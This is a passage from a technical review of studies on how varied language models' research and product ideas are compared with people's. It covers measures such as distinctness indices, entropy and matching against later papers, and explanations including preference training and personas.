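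There is also no human figure to compare with the 5%. The 49 people in the Stanford study wrote one idea each, spread over seven topics. One researcher writing 4,000 ideas on a single topic would probably repeat ideas too. A fairer comparison might be 4,000 researchers with one idea each, and nobody has run that experiment.

Smaller comparisons in other fields suggest that people repeat each other less than a model repeats itself. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), the average similarity between two product ideas was 0.221 for students and 0.414 for GPT-4. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) reports an experiment on ideas for artworks in which a GPT model choosing from a fixed list of concepts had an average repetition rate of 59.0% across its runs. The rate for people was significantly lower. The model's rate rose to 74.3% when it could use any concept, so the fixed list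 did not cause its repetition.

### Why other studies report more varied ideas

Some studies describe models' research ideas as distinct or diverse, and most of the disagreement comes from what they measure. Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, gave four models papers from five fields, including chemistry and economics, after removing the passages on future work. Each model had to suggest future research in bullet points. Kumar and colleagues then calculated an Idea Distinctness Index for each paper:

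Idea Distinctness Index = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of ideas for that paper

They averaged the index over the papers in each field and found that Claude 2 gave more varied ideas than GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0.

This setup is unlikely to show much repetition. The model writes all its ideas for a paper in one reply, so its context includes the full text of the earlier ideas, not just their titles. Each new paper also supplies new material. Because the index never compares ideas across papers, a model could make the same suggestions for every paper without lowering its score.

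A large set of ideas can also score well on the Idea Distinctness Index when almost all of them are repeats, because the index averages the distances between ideas. For example, if a set of 4,000 contains 20 copies of each of 200 distinct ideas, 95% of the set are repeats by the Stanford rule. But each idea has only 19 copies among the other 3,999, so the average distance between two ideas is less than 0.5% lower than among the original 200.

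Some studies, including that of Chen and Zhang, report the share of ideas that are distinct. This share tends to fall as a generator writes more, so the same generator can look more repetitive in a larger test. By the Stanford rule, a generator with 200 equally likely ideas would give about 63 distinct ones in its first 75, or 84%, but only 200 in 4,000, or 5%.

### What newer models do

Nobody appears to have repeated the 4,000-idea count with a model from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on newer models comes from smaller samples. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real users, repeating each request 50 times. They report detailed results for 25 models, the newest from early 2025. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average embedding similarity between the 50 answers was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues show that answers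 to the same request can score that high on this embedding even when their ideas differ, so the figure overstates how often ideas repeat.

Comparing older and newer models with the same method avoids part of that problem. Qiu and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per request from five families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with one release per family from 2024, 2025 and 2026. They compared answers from the same model on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Between 2024 and 2026, 22 of the measures changed significantly, and on 17 of those the answers became more alike. Newer models give less varied answers by this test, though many of the measures concern how an answer is written rather than what it proposes.

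The trend is less clear for research ideas. Wang and colleagues compared 2025 and 2026 releases from four model families on the same machine-learning topics. Ideas written without papers became slightly more varied (the average cosine distance rose by 0.027), while the variety of ideas based on papers hardly changed. Among the families, Qwen's ideas became more varied and Nemotron's became less varied.

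Neither comparison establishes what the Stanford count would be if the study were repeated today. Wang and colleagues used 50 ideas per topic and condition, too few to detect a plateau that only appears after hundreds. Both studies of model generations also used fairly small open-weight models, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### Do different companies' models have different ideas?

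A developer who stops getting new ideas from one model could switch to another company's. Five models with 200 different ideas each would supply 1,000 in total if none of their ideas overlapped, but only 200 if they all had the same ones.

The best comparison with people comes from *We're Different, We're the Same*, in which Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to models from seven companies and to 102 people. In one test, participants listed creative uses for everyday objects such as a fork or a hammer. Wenger and Kenett combined each participant's uses for an object into one text and measured the distance between texts with the same embedding network as the Stanford study. The distance averaged 0.459 between two models and 0.738 between two people. The models were also closer to each other than the people were on two word-association tests. Yet individually, the models'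 uses for objects scored slightly higher for originality than the people's (0.711 against 0.696).

Models could appear similar just because they phrase their answers in the same way, so Wenger and Kenett repeated the analysis using only one-word answers. The distances were then 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, so the gap shrank by half. Five of Meta's Llama models differed from each other almost as much as models from different companies did, with average distances of 0.441 and 0.445 on the same objects.

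Jiang and colleagues found similar overlap on requests from real users. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Those two models used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, including "with bold, eye-catching".

Schaeffer and colleagues object that these similarity scores have no suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues compare them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, and score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. This explains much of the similarity but not all of it. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas.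 Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so Wenger and Kenett's study is the stronger evidence that models' answers overlap more than people's do, although listing uses for a fork is very different from designing an experiment.

Whether companies' models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the object test, the average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests used by Jiang and colleagues, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues have not yet ruled out that changes in answer length contributed.

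Qiu and colleagues also found that the distance between models' whole-text embeddings fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026, while their sentence-by-sentence distance, which agreed better with human judgements of meaning, rose by 9.6%. Newer models may be more alike in their general themes but differ more in the specific points they make. Those specific points matter for research ideas, because two proposals on the same theme can require different experiments.

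Solving design problems is closer to research than listing uses for a fork. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested models from five companies on 81 short briefs, such as designing an irrigation system or promoting diversity at a university. Prompts that asked for unconventional solutions made individual ideas more novel, but the models kept proposing similar solutions, many of them digital. The paper did not count how many distinct ideas each additional model contributed. For research ideas, that count would show how many of a second model's 200 ideas are missing from the first model's 200.

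## Do model ideas cover a narrower range than human research?

Three large comparisons from 2026 found that language models' research ideas vary less than published papers do. The difference was clearest in the reasons given for the ideas. Models justified about half of their ideas by pointing to separate lines of work that nobody had connected, whereas only about one in eight published papers started from that kind of gap. These comparisons are strong evidence about how model ideas differ from published research, but weaker evidence about how they differ from all the ideas researchers have, because many of those never become papers.

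Ideas can cover a narrow range without repeating each other. Si and colleagues counted near-duplicates among 4,000 ideas per topic, but a model could write one idea on each of 4,000 topics, with no near-duplicates, and still approach every topic in the same way.

### One new idea from the same earlier studies

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave models the starting point of a real paper and compared their ideas with the one the paper's authors pursued. They used 11,683 papers, of which 5,994 came from three machine learning conferences and 5,689 from Nature Communications, a journal that covers the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model identified the core idea and the earlier studies that most directly shaped it, about six on average. They instructed the model to leave out any study if the paper's authors would probably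 have had the same idea without it.

Nine models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies, and each wrote one new idea per set. This controls for subject matter, so a model's ideas cannot look narrow merely because it keeps returning to the same topic.

Every idea had a motivation and a method. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models, gave each motivation one of seven main labels for the kind of gap it described:

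- a contradiction
- a missing explanation
- assumptions that are too narrow
- missing evidence
- a risk of failure
- a shortage of resources such as time or computing power
- a "bridge opportunity", meaning separate literatures or methods that somebody could connect

It also gave each method one of seven labels, such as formal theory, systematic measurement, tool building, or synthesis (combining existing approaches). The labels don't depend on the subject, so a bridge idea about batteries and one about translation count as the same kind.

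### Measuring distance and spread

To see how Chen and colleagues compared the labels, suppose people and a model each write 100 ideas, and there are only four kinds of gap.

| Kind of gap | Human ideas | Model ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge opportunity | 10 | 60 |
| Missing explanation | 40 | 30 |
| Missing evidence | 30 | 5 |
| Shortage of resources | 20 | 5 |

Total variation distance measures how far apart the two sets of shares are:

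total variation distance = ½ × sum of the differences between the human share and the model share, ignoring signs

Here it is ½ × (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.50, so half of the model's ideas would need a different label for the two columns to match.

Normalised entropy measures how evenly one set spreads over the labels. With p as the share of ideas that have a given label, it is:

normalised entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p) ÷ log₂(number of labels)

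The result is 1 if every label is equally common and 0 if all the ideas have the same label. In the example, the human ideas score 1.85 ÷ 2 = 0.92 and the model's ideas score 1.40 ÷ 2 = 0.70.

Only entropy measures narrowness. If the model's shares were 20, 30, 40 and 10, its entropy would equal the human figure, but the two sets would still favour different gaps.

### Bridges and combinations

| | Human ideas | Nine models |
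|---|---|---|
| Bridge opportunity as the gap | 12.1% | 47.1 to 64.2% |
| Synthesis as the method | 5.1% | 22.5 to 38.7% |
| Normalised entropy, gaps | 0.926 | 0.550 to 0.758 |
| Normalised entropy, methods | 0.920 | 0.723 to 0.879 |
| Distance from human ideas, gaps | – | 0.348 to 0.521 |
| Distance from human ideas, methods | – | 0.211 to 0.391 |

Ideas from all nine models had a narrower spread than the human ideas on both lists, and the difference was larger for gaps than for methods. For example, 52% of the ideas from DeepSeek-V4-Flash began with a bridge opportunity and 26% with a missing explanation, while the other five kinds of gap made up the remaining 22%. Only 183 of its 11,683 ideas addressed a shortage of resources.

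The results differ considerably by field. In machine learning, bridge ideas made up 58.7 to 82.3% of the models' ideas, compared with 14.0% for people. For the papers from Nature Communications, the figures were 24.3 to 54.2% and 10.2%. Human methods were less evenly spread in the natural sciences than in machine learning, with an entropy of 0.790, and the ideas of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came close, at 0.741. The evidence that models have a much narrower range of methods therefore comes mostly from machine learning.

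Chen and colleagues also had a model reduce each human idea, and each idea from two of the models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B), to a single sentence to compare the main verbs. "Integrate" was the main verb for 34.2% of the model ideas and 2.4% of the human ones. "Replace", as in swapping out one faulty component, was the main verb for 0.9% of the model ideas and 9.1% of the human ones. Given the same earlier studies, the two models wrote ideas that were more similar to each other (an average cosine similarity of 0.83) than to the human idea (0.72 for Qwen and 0.78 for DeepSeek).

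Ideas can be specific and careful but still cover a narrow range. GPT-5.4-mini also scored how precisely each idea identified an obstacle, from 0 to 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60, slightly above the human average of 2.56. Claude's ideas also contained less generic wording than the human ones. Yet its entropy for gaps was 0.737, well below the human 0.926. Someone who read only a few of Claude's ideas might find nothing wrong with them.

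### Longer summaries and more reasoning

Chen and colleagues tested whether the models resorted to connecting papers because they had seen only abstracts. They ran the test on 1,000 of the papers with Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model read the full text of the earlier studies and summarized each one's motivation, method and main insight, and these summaries replaced the abstracts. The number of bridge ideas rose from 456 to 551 for Qwen and from 489 to 521 for DeepSeek. For both models, the distance from the human ideas grew on both lists.

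Reasoning had a larger effect. Both models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. With this mode on, Qwen's share of bridge ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1%, and its entropy for gaps fell from 0.658 to 0.481. DeepSeek's share rose from 52.2% to 59.1%, and its entropy fell from 0.683 to 0.620. The share of synthesis methods also rose, by 13.5 percentage points for Qwen and 8.2 for DeepSeek. The natural sciences were again an exception, with both models' methods becoming slightly more evenly spread.

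These tests show that more detail and more reasoning do not automatically widen the range of ideas. However, they covered only two models, one of them small, and the first test replaced one kind of summary with another, so they do not establish what the strongest models would do with complete papers.

The instructions may have caused some of the bridging. The original prompt described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas" and asked for a motivation that would "synthesize the research gap". When Chen and colleagues used more neutral words, Qwen's share of bridge ideas fell from 49.7% to 44.9%, but DeepSeek's rose from 52.2% to 54.5%, so the wording explains little. However, both prompts required the models to base their idea only on the listed papers, a restriction that the researchers who wrote the real papers did not have. A person given only six abstracts might also look for a way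 to connect them.

### Proposals compared with the next year's papers

*IdeaTaste*, a benchmark by Shanshan Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, avoids that restriction by having model agents find their own papers to read. It covers four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (programs that learn to predict how an environment will change) and automated research. For each area, the researchers collected 30,000 to 95,000 papers from 2025 or earlier. Agents built on six models searched these collections, read abstracts and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total. The researchers then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026.

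The agents worked under four conditions. "Free" agents received only a description of the area. "Topic" agents each received one topic, such as reinforcement learning in robotics. "Landscape" agents received no topic but saw a list of the most common tasks and methods in the area's 2025 papers, with the share of papers for each. "Frontier" agents had a topic and could also read proposals other agents had written in an earlier round.

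To compare ideas, one model summarised every paper and proposal in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each document, software found the five most similar documents in the comparison set, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided which parts agreed. Rare agreements count for more:

weight of a part = −log₂(share of human papers that agree with another human paper on that part)

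In machine learning systems, for instance, 43% of the 2026 papers share a motivation with another 2026 paper, but only 4% share an approach. The weights are therefore about 1.2 for motivation and 4.6 for approach. The two main measures are averages of these weighted agreements:

idea matching = weighted share of the parts of human papers that also appear in a similar proposal

idea diversity = 1 − weighted share of the parts of proposals that also appear in a similar proposal from the same set

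One of the 2026 papers illustrates what counts as agreement between a proposal and a paper. Some language models consist of many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few for each word. A small device cannot hold them all in memory, so it has to keep fetching the missing ones, which slows it down. The paper's method is to retrain the component that chooses experts so that it favours recently used ones. One proposal was also to retrain that component to reuse experts, and it matched the paper on problem, motivation, approach and plan. Another was to leave the model unchanged and predict from the topic of the user's prompt which experts the model would need. It matched only on problem and motivation, which together carry about a quarter of the weight.

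### Varied proposals that still miss the human ones

On average, the proposals covered about 2% of the weighted content of the 2026 papers. By the same measure, the papers covered only about 12% of one another's content, so Zhong and colleagues report the proposals' coverage as 18% of the human level.

The information given to the agents had a large effect on diversity and almost none on matching. These are the scores for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in automated research, with 300 proposals per condition:

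| Condition | Idea matching | Idea diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 1.7% | 23.2% |
| Landscape | 1.9% | 22.5% |
| Topic | 2.1% | 55.8% |
| Frontier | 1.8% | 73.6% |
| 2026 papers, compared with one another | 10.5% | 87.5% |

No model reached the human level of diversity in any area. K2 Horizon, a large open model released in September 2026, came closest, with 84.6% in the frontier condition for machine learning systems, compared with 85.0% for the papers. But repeats are less likely among 300 proposals than among the 5,188 papers in that area, so equal scores would not mean equal variety. K2 Horizon's proposals also covered only 1.3% of the papers' content, so even a fairly varied set can miss most of what researchers do.

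Zhong and colleagues found that generating more proposals did not close the gap in matching. They expanded the free and topic sets of two models to the size of the human set, which took 3.8 to 17 times as many proposals. Matching rose slowly and then levelled off well below the human level.

Equal-sized sets also allow a fairer comparison of range. In automated research, the 1,136 human papers addressed 200 kinds of task. The same number of free proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash addressed 36, and the ten most common kinds made up 94% of task labels, compared with 44% for the papers. In the frontier condition, the model covered 192 kinds of task, nearly as many as people did, but it still missed about half of the human combinations of task and method, weighted by how common they were.

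The most common type of idea depended on the setting. In automated research, DeepSeek mostly proposed building benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems, rather than connecting literatures. In every area and condition, at least 99% of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's proposals offered a new method rather than a theory, an empirical study, a tool or an argument. The preference for connecting literatures may therefore be partly due to the task Chen and colleagues set, but in both studies the ideas were heavily concentrated in a few types.

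Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the right problems but fail to turn them into the approaches researchers choose. Their figures only partly support this, because human papers also share problems far more often than approaches (28% versus 4% in machine learning systems research). Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human level on every part of the summary, so its proposals were not unusually weak on approach.

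### Published papers are a filtered sample

Dahl (2026) argues that filtering could explain much of Chen and colleagues' result, because a researcher may have dozens of ideas for every paper, while the models' ideas were not filtered. Bridge ideas, which apply a method from one field in another, are easy to think of, and colleagues or reviewers can easily reject the weak ones. If they do, bridge ideas would be rare in print even if researchers had them constantly.

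Some arithmetic shows how strong the filter would have to be. Suppose 47.1% of researchers' first ideas were bridge ideas, the lowest figure among the nine models. For only 12.1% of published ideas to be of this kind, a bridge idea would need to be about 6.5 times less likely than other ideas to reach publication:

(0.471 ÷ 0.529) ÷ (0.121 ÷ 0.879) ≈ 6.5

With the highest model figure, 64.2%, the answer is about 13. A filter that strong would be surprising, but a weaker one could explain part of the gap. There is some reason to expect a weaker filter, because reviewers in the Stanford study often described the human ideas as known techniques applied to new problems, and most of those ideas were only days old.

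Dahl proposes giving researchers the same sets of earlier studies and asking for their first ideas. Nobody appears to have done this. The same objection applies to *IdeaTaste*, although its human set includes preprints, which may not have passed peer review.

Studies of other kinds of ideas have compared models' ideas with unfiltered ideas from people. Students' product ideas were more varied than GPT-4's, and the uses people suggested for everyday objects were more varied than those suggested by models from seven companies. Selection for publication cannot explain those differences, so it probably does not explain the whole difference for research ideas either.

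An unfiltered human group also matters because people reuse familiar solutions too, and some tasks leave little room for variety. To account for this, *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) divides the diversity of the models' ideas by that of unaided people's ideas on the same task. A ratio of 1 means that the models' ideas are as varied as those of unaided people. For research ideas, the published comparisons give only a rough substitute for this ratio.

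### Can models be trusted to label and rewrite the ideas?

GPT-5.4-mini labelled all the ideas, including its own, and a model may describe ideas differently from a person. Two of the three authors checked 150 of its labels. Their agreement with it (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.84 for gaps and 0.81 for methods, but they could see the model's label before judging, which probably raised agreement. Still, labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain the difference between models and humans. Thirty-five of every 100 ideas would need a different label to bring even the lowest model figure for bridge ideas down to the human level, and that assumes no similar error among the human ideas.

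The check on *IdeaTaste* was better designed but smaller. Three people compared 40 pairs of summaries without seeing the model's verdicts. The model's verdicts agreed with the majority's on 87.5% of decisions about problems and approaches, but on only 70% about motivations and 72.5% about research plans. Mistakes at that rate could easily distort a matching score of 2%. The error rate across all pairs is probably lower, though, because the researchers chose difficult pairs for the check.

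Rewriting may also have distorted the comparison. Chen and colleagues had a model turn the human papers into short motivations and methods, whereas the model ideas were in that form from the start. A finished paper is also written with hindsight, after the researchers have learned which component mattered. That could make "replace this part" more common among human ideas and "integrate these methods" less common.

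Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, avoided both the labels and the unequal treatment. They used five models and five ways of generating ideas to produce 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. A single model then summarised the ideas and the human papers in the same format, and they compared embeddings of each summary's research question and method. The average cosine distance between two ideas in the same area was 7.5% lower for the models (0.554) than for the human papers (0.599).

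Model ideas covered a narrower range than the papers in every field except mathematics, 11 of the 12. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the only commercial model tested, had the lowest breadth of the five models, at 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the papers in its smaller sample. One of the five ways of generating ideas used a single prompt, and the other four added steps such as literature searches, self-criticism or debate between agents. Compared with the single prompt, two of the four narrowed the gap, one barely changed it and one widened it slightly.

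Average distance can differ by only 7.5% even when the number of bridge ideas differs fourfold, because even outright copies barely change the average in a large set, and two bridge ideas about different diseases can be far apart. Tang and Yang's result therefore confirms that model ideas are more concentrated, but gives little indication of how serious the concentration is. Their human ideas also came from published papers, so the same filter applies to them.

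Evidence from another field suggests that rewriting does not create the difference. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, 80 to 90% of the gap in variety between students' and GPT-4's product ideas remained after all the ideas were rephrased.

### Overlooked opportunities or weaker ideas?

A model that proposed ideas researchers had neglected would score badly on matching published research but could still be very useful. Matching is also a poor guide to quality. Of the six models in *IdeaTaste*, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from human reviewers.

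Those ratings came from 11 experienced reviewers, who assessed 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which was which. Half of the documents in each group had a counterpart in the other group that addressed at least the same problem, and half had none. Each document received two reviews, and Zhong and colleagues converted the average scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Average score | Papers with a counterpart | Proposals with a counterpart | Papers without | Proposals without |
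|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 53.5 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 46.6 |
| Overall | 50.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 37.9 |

The unmatched proposals scored about the same as the matched ones for contribution and overall, but lower for feasibility and expected success. If they were mostly overlooked opportunities, they should have scored at least as well, so Zhong and colleagues infer that they are weaker directions.

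That is a reasonable reading of the averages, but the evidence is thin. The two groups of proposals differ in expected success by 7.6 points, less than a third of one step on the reviewers' five-step scale. Each group had only 48 proposals, and the results have no margins of error. The much larger gap between proposals and papers is harder to interpret, because reviewers saw the abstracts, and a finished paper's abstract often reports that the method worked. Reviewers also identified the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of their reviews, so the comparison was not really blind, and a dislike of AI-generated text could have lowered the scores.

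Averages can also hide good proposals. The 16 proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower for feasibility and expected success. One reviewer mistook an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 for a human paper and gave it an overall score of 75.

The unmatched proposals were not simply copies of older work. Zhong and colleagues found that papers from 2025 and earlier contained 4 to 6% of the weighted content of DeepSeek's proposals in automated research. They contained 10% of the content of the 2026 human papers, partly because research groups continue their own projects. By this measure the model ideas were further from existing work than the human ones, which fits the high novelty ratings in the Stanford study. But an idea may have no close predecessor because researchers saw little reason to pursue it.

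Tang and Yang seem to find the opposite, but they compared ideas only with the five papers that each agent started from, not with everything published. Their model ideas were closer to those five papers than later human papers were (an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410). An agent can stay on the subject of its starting papers and still propose a method that appears in none of them. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was missing from the starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method.

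*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) found human responses in regions that model responses rarely reach, and these regions persisted across 66 models. The human responses there did not appear to be low-performing, so the models' narrower range does not seem to come from leaving out only weak ideas.

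## Why do models return to the same ideas?

A language model repeats its ideas largely because every request starts from the same learned probabilities, whereas each person starts from different knowledge. In experiments, giving each request a different starting point made the ideas much more varied, which supports this explanation. Training on human preferences probably adds to the repetition, but the evidence comes mostly from comparing finished models and rarely concerns research ideas. Discussion between several copies of a model may also make ideas more alike, though the main study is inconsistent about which kinds of discussion have this effect.

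### Many samples from one model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two requests with the same prompt can therefore produce different ideas, but both start from the same probabilities. If a model has a 30% chance of suggesting a fitness tracker first, it will do so in about 300 of 1,000 separate requests.

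A thousand people would produce more varied ideas than a model does, because they know different things. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) give the example that a birdwatcher might think of an app that plans hikes around bird migration, while a software engineer who likes sedentary hobbies might turn workouts into a game. They call this division of knowledge between people "knowledge partitioning". A model has learned from text by both birdwatchers and engineers, but it combines everything in a single set of probabilities.

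Deng and colleagues distinguish two causes of repetition. A lack of partitioning makes separate sessions resemble each other, while fixation, the tendency to stay close to one's own earlier ideas, makes the ideas within one session resemble each other. Fixation could arise in a model because each new token depends on all the text so far, so an early idea for a device with sensors makes further sensors more likely. The Stanford generator put the titles of its earlier ideas in each prompt, so both mechanisms could have contributed to its repeats.

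To measure the two separately, Deng and colleagues asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness products each, one at a time. GPT-4o then sorted every idea by fitness goal, psychological need and product form, using 28 categories that allow 810 combinations. A portable dumbbell set for holidays, for instance, counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The researchers preferred categories to embeddings because embedding similarity also depends on wording. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a cosine similarity of 0.71, while two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37.

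In two more groups, each GPT-4o session received a persona, a short description of someone whose perspective it should take. One group used personas of founders and other well-known figures from the fitness industry. The other used personas of ordinary people, picked at random from a large collection, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

| | Combinations among all ideas | Categories in ten participants' first ideas | New categories per additional idea |
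|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.29 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 8.71 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o with fitness-industry personas | 164 | 12.32 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 208 | 14.05 | 0.88 |

The difference in starting points is clearest in the figures for first ideas, which show that starting afresh adds more variety for people than for GPT-4o. One person's first idea falls into three categories, and each of the next nine adds 1.02 new ones, for a total of about 12. The first ideas of ten people cover 14. With GPT-4o, ten ideas from one session also cover about 12 categories, but the first ideas of ten sessions cover fewer than nine.

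The July 2026 study *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found the same thing with product ideas for college students. The average cosine distance between GPT-4o's ideas was 0.679 when it wrote many per session, but only 0.452 when each idea came from a new session.

The persona results are good evidence that the model can produce a wider range of ideas than it normally does, since only the prompt changed. The effect is unlikely to come from extra text simply disturbing the probabilities. In the product study, adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt barely changed the average distance (0.686), while random personas raised it to 0.757. Choosing tokens more randomly does not solve the problem. When Deng and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable, from 1.0 to 1.5, the number of combinations rose only from 89 to 97. At 2.0 the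 text was often garbled.

These experiments do not show when the model acquired its narrow starting point. Deng and colleagues attribute it to both the initial training on text and the later training on human preferences, but they tested only finished models, which have gone through both. The two newer models do not show a common trend, though Deng and colleagues suggest that the problem is getting worse. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the first ideas of ten sessions covered 4.22 categories on average, where ten identical ideas would cover three. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they covered 9.14, slightly more than with the older GPT-4o.

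### Do early ideas hold back later ones?

The evidence for fixation is weaker. Deng and colleagues point out that people and GPT-4o both added about one new category per idea, out of a possible three. But even someone with no fixation would repeat categories by chance. If they picked each idea's goal, need and form evenly at random, they would add about 1.75 new categories per idea over ten ideas. Some categories are also more popular than others, which lowers the figure further. Fixation can therefore explain only part of the gap between one and three.

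In a second experiment, GPT-4o wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from each other, and then expanded them into full ideas. The rate of new categories rose from 1.02 to 1.35, and from 0.88 to 1.07 with ordinary personas. A similar procedure left people's rate almost unchanged, at 1.04 compared with 1.02. In samples of 83 participants, GPT-4o with both personas and this procedure reached 240 combinations, compared with 196 for people working normally.

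Deng and colleagues argue that short titles give the model less text to imitate when it writes later ideas. That may be right, but the procedure also told the model to make its ideas different, and the model produced all ten together instead of one by one. The experiment shows that instructions can reduce repetition within a session, but not that the early ideas caused the repetition. Testing that would require changing the first idea and checking whether the later ones follow.

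The product study includes two tests that address this more directly. Adding six successful ideas from earlier courses to GPT-4's prompt raised the average similarity of its ideas from 0.414 to 0.428, so the examples narrowed its ideas slightly at most. In the other test, a model received 100 existing ideas and made each one bolder, twice. The average distance between the ideas was then just 0.575, and many of the products now had a scent. A shared early idea cannot easily explain this, because the model started from 100 separate ideas. More likely, the model has a few standard ways of making a product bolder.

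### Training on what people prefer

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training on a huge collection of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a reliable assistant. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people compare answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer.

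Preference training could reduce variety even if raters have only a slight taste for the familiar. In its simplest mathematical form, it changes the probability of each answer as follows, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

The reward represents how much raters like an answer, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its old probabilities. Suppose several ideas are equally good, but raters like familiar ones a little more, so that the reward is α × log(old probability). The formula then becomes:

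new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α ÷ β)

For example, three ideas might start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the new probabilities are 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. With an exponent of 4, the third idea falls to 2.2%, although no rater thought it was worse than the others. A weak preference (a small α) is enough to cause this drop if β is small too.

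Raters seem to have a typicality bias: they tend to favour answers to which base models give a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues found this in a 2025 paper on verbalized sampling, a technique in which a model lists several answers with their probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which reports their finding, adds that collecting more ratings does not remove the effect.

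This correlation does not show how much of the repetition comes from the raters. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and familiar ones may be easier to follow. The raters were also not judging research ideas. When experts did judge them in the Stanford study, overall scores rose strongly with novelty, so preference training on expert ratings of ideas might have a different effect.

Comparisons of base and post-trained models provide more direct evidence. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites studies in which post-trained models had less conceptual variety than their base versions and did worse at open-ended creative tasks. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) also concludes from earlier work that post-training is the cause researchers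 have identified most consistently.

Base models are hard to compare fairly because they often go off topic, and the irrelevant text makes their answers look more varied. Peter and colleagues asked eight families of open models for solutions to climate change. To exclude irrelevant text, they used a model to extract the relevant terms and measured only how much those terms differed.

Researchers disagree about which part of post-training reduces variety. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and that direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, reduced it. After post-training, a model's answers to the same question all had the same basic meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. But factual questions often have only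 one right answer, so this uniformity may partly be an improvement.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports experiments in which supervised fine-tuning made answers more varied or less varied, depending on the model and the data. Rios-Sialer cites work that attributes the loss of diversity to the mix of post-training data. These explanations overlap, since preference training reinforces whatever its data favour, but one suggests changing the training method and the other changing the data.

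### When several agents discuss an idea

Some idea generators use several agents, often copies of one model with different instructions, in the hope that discussion will bring in more perspectives. Chen, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (April 2026). Most groups consisted of three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which discussed a machine learning topic over several rounds and then wrote one research proposal. For each setting, they ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, producing 1,000 proposals.

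They measured diversity with the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct items a set effectively contains. It divides a table of cosine similarities between the n proposals by n and uses the eigenvalues of the result, numbers that describe how the proposals spread over different directions:

Vendi score = e^(−sum of λ × log λ), where λ stands for each eigenvalue

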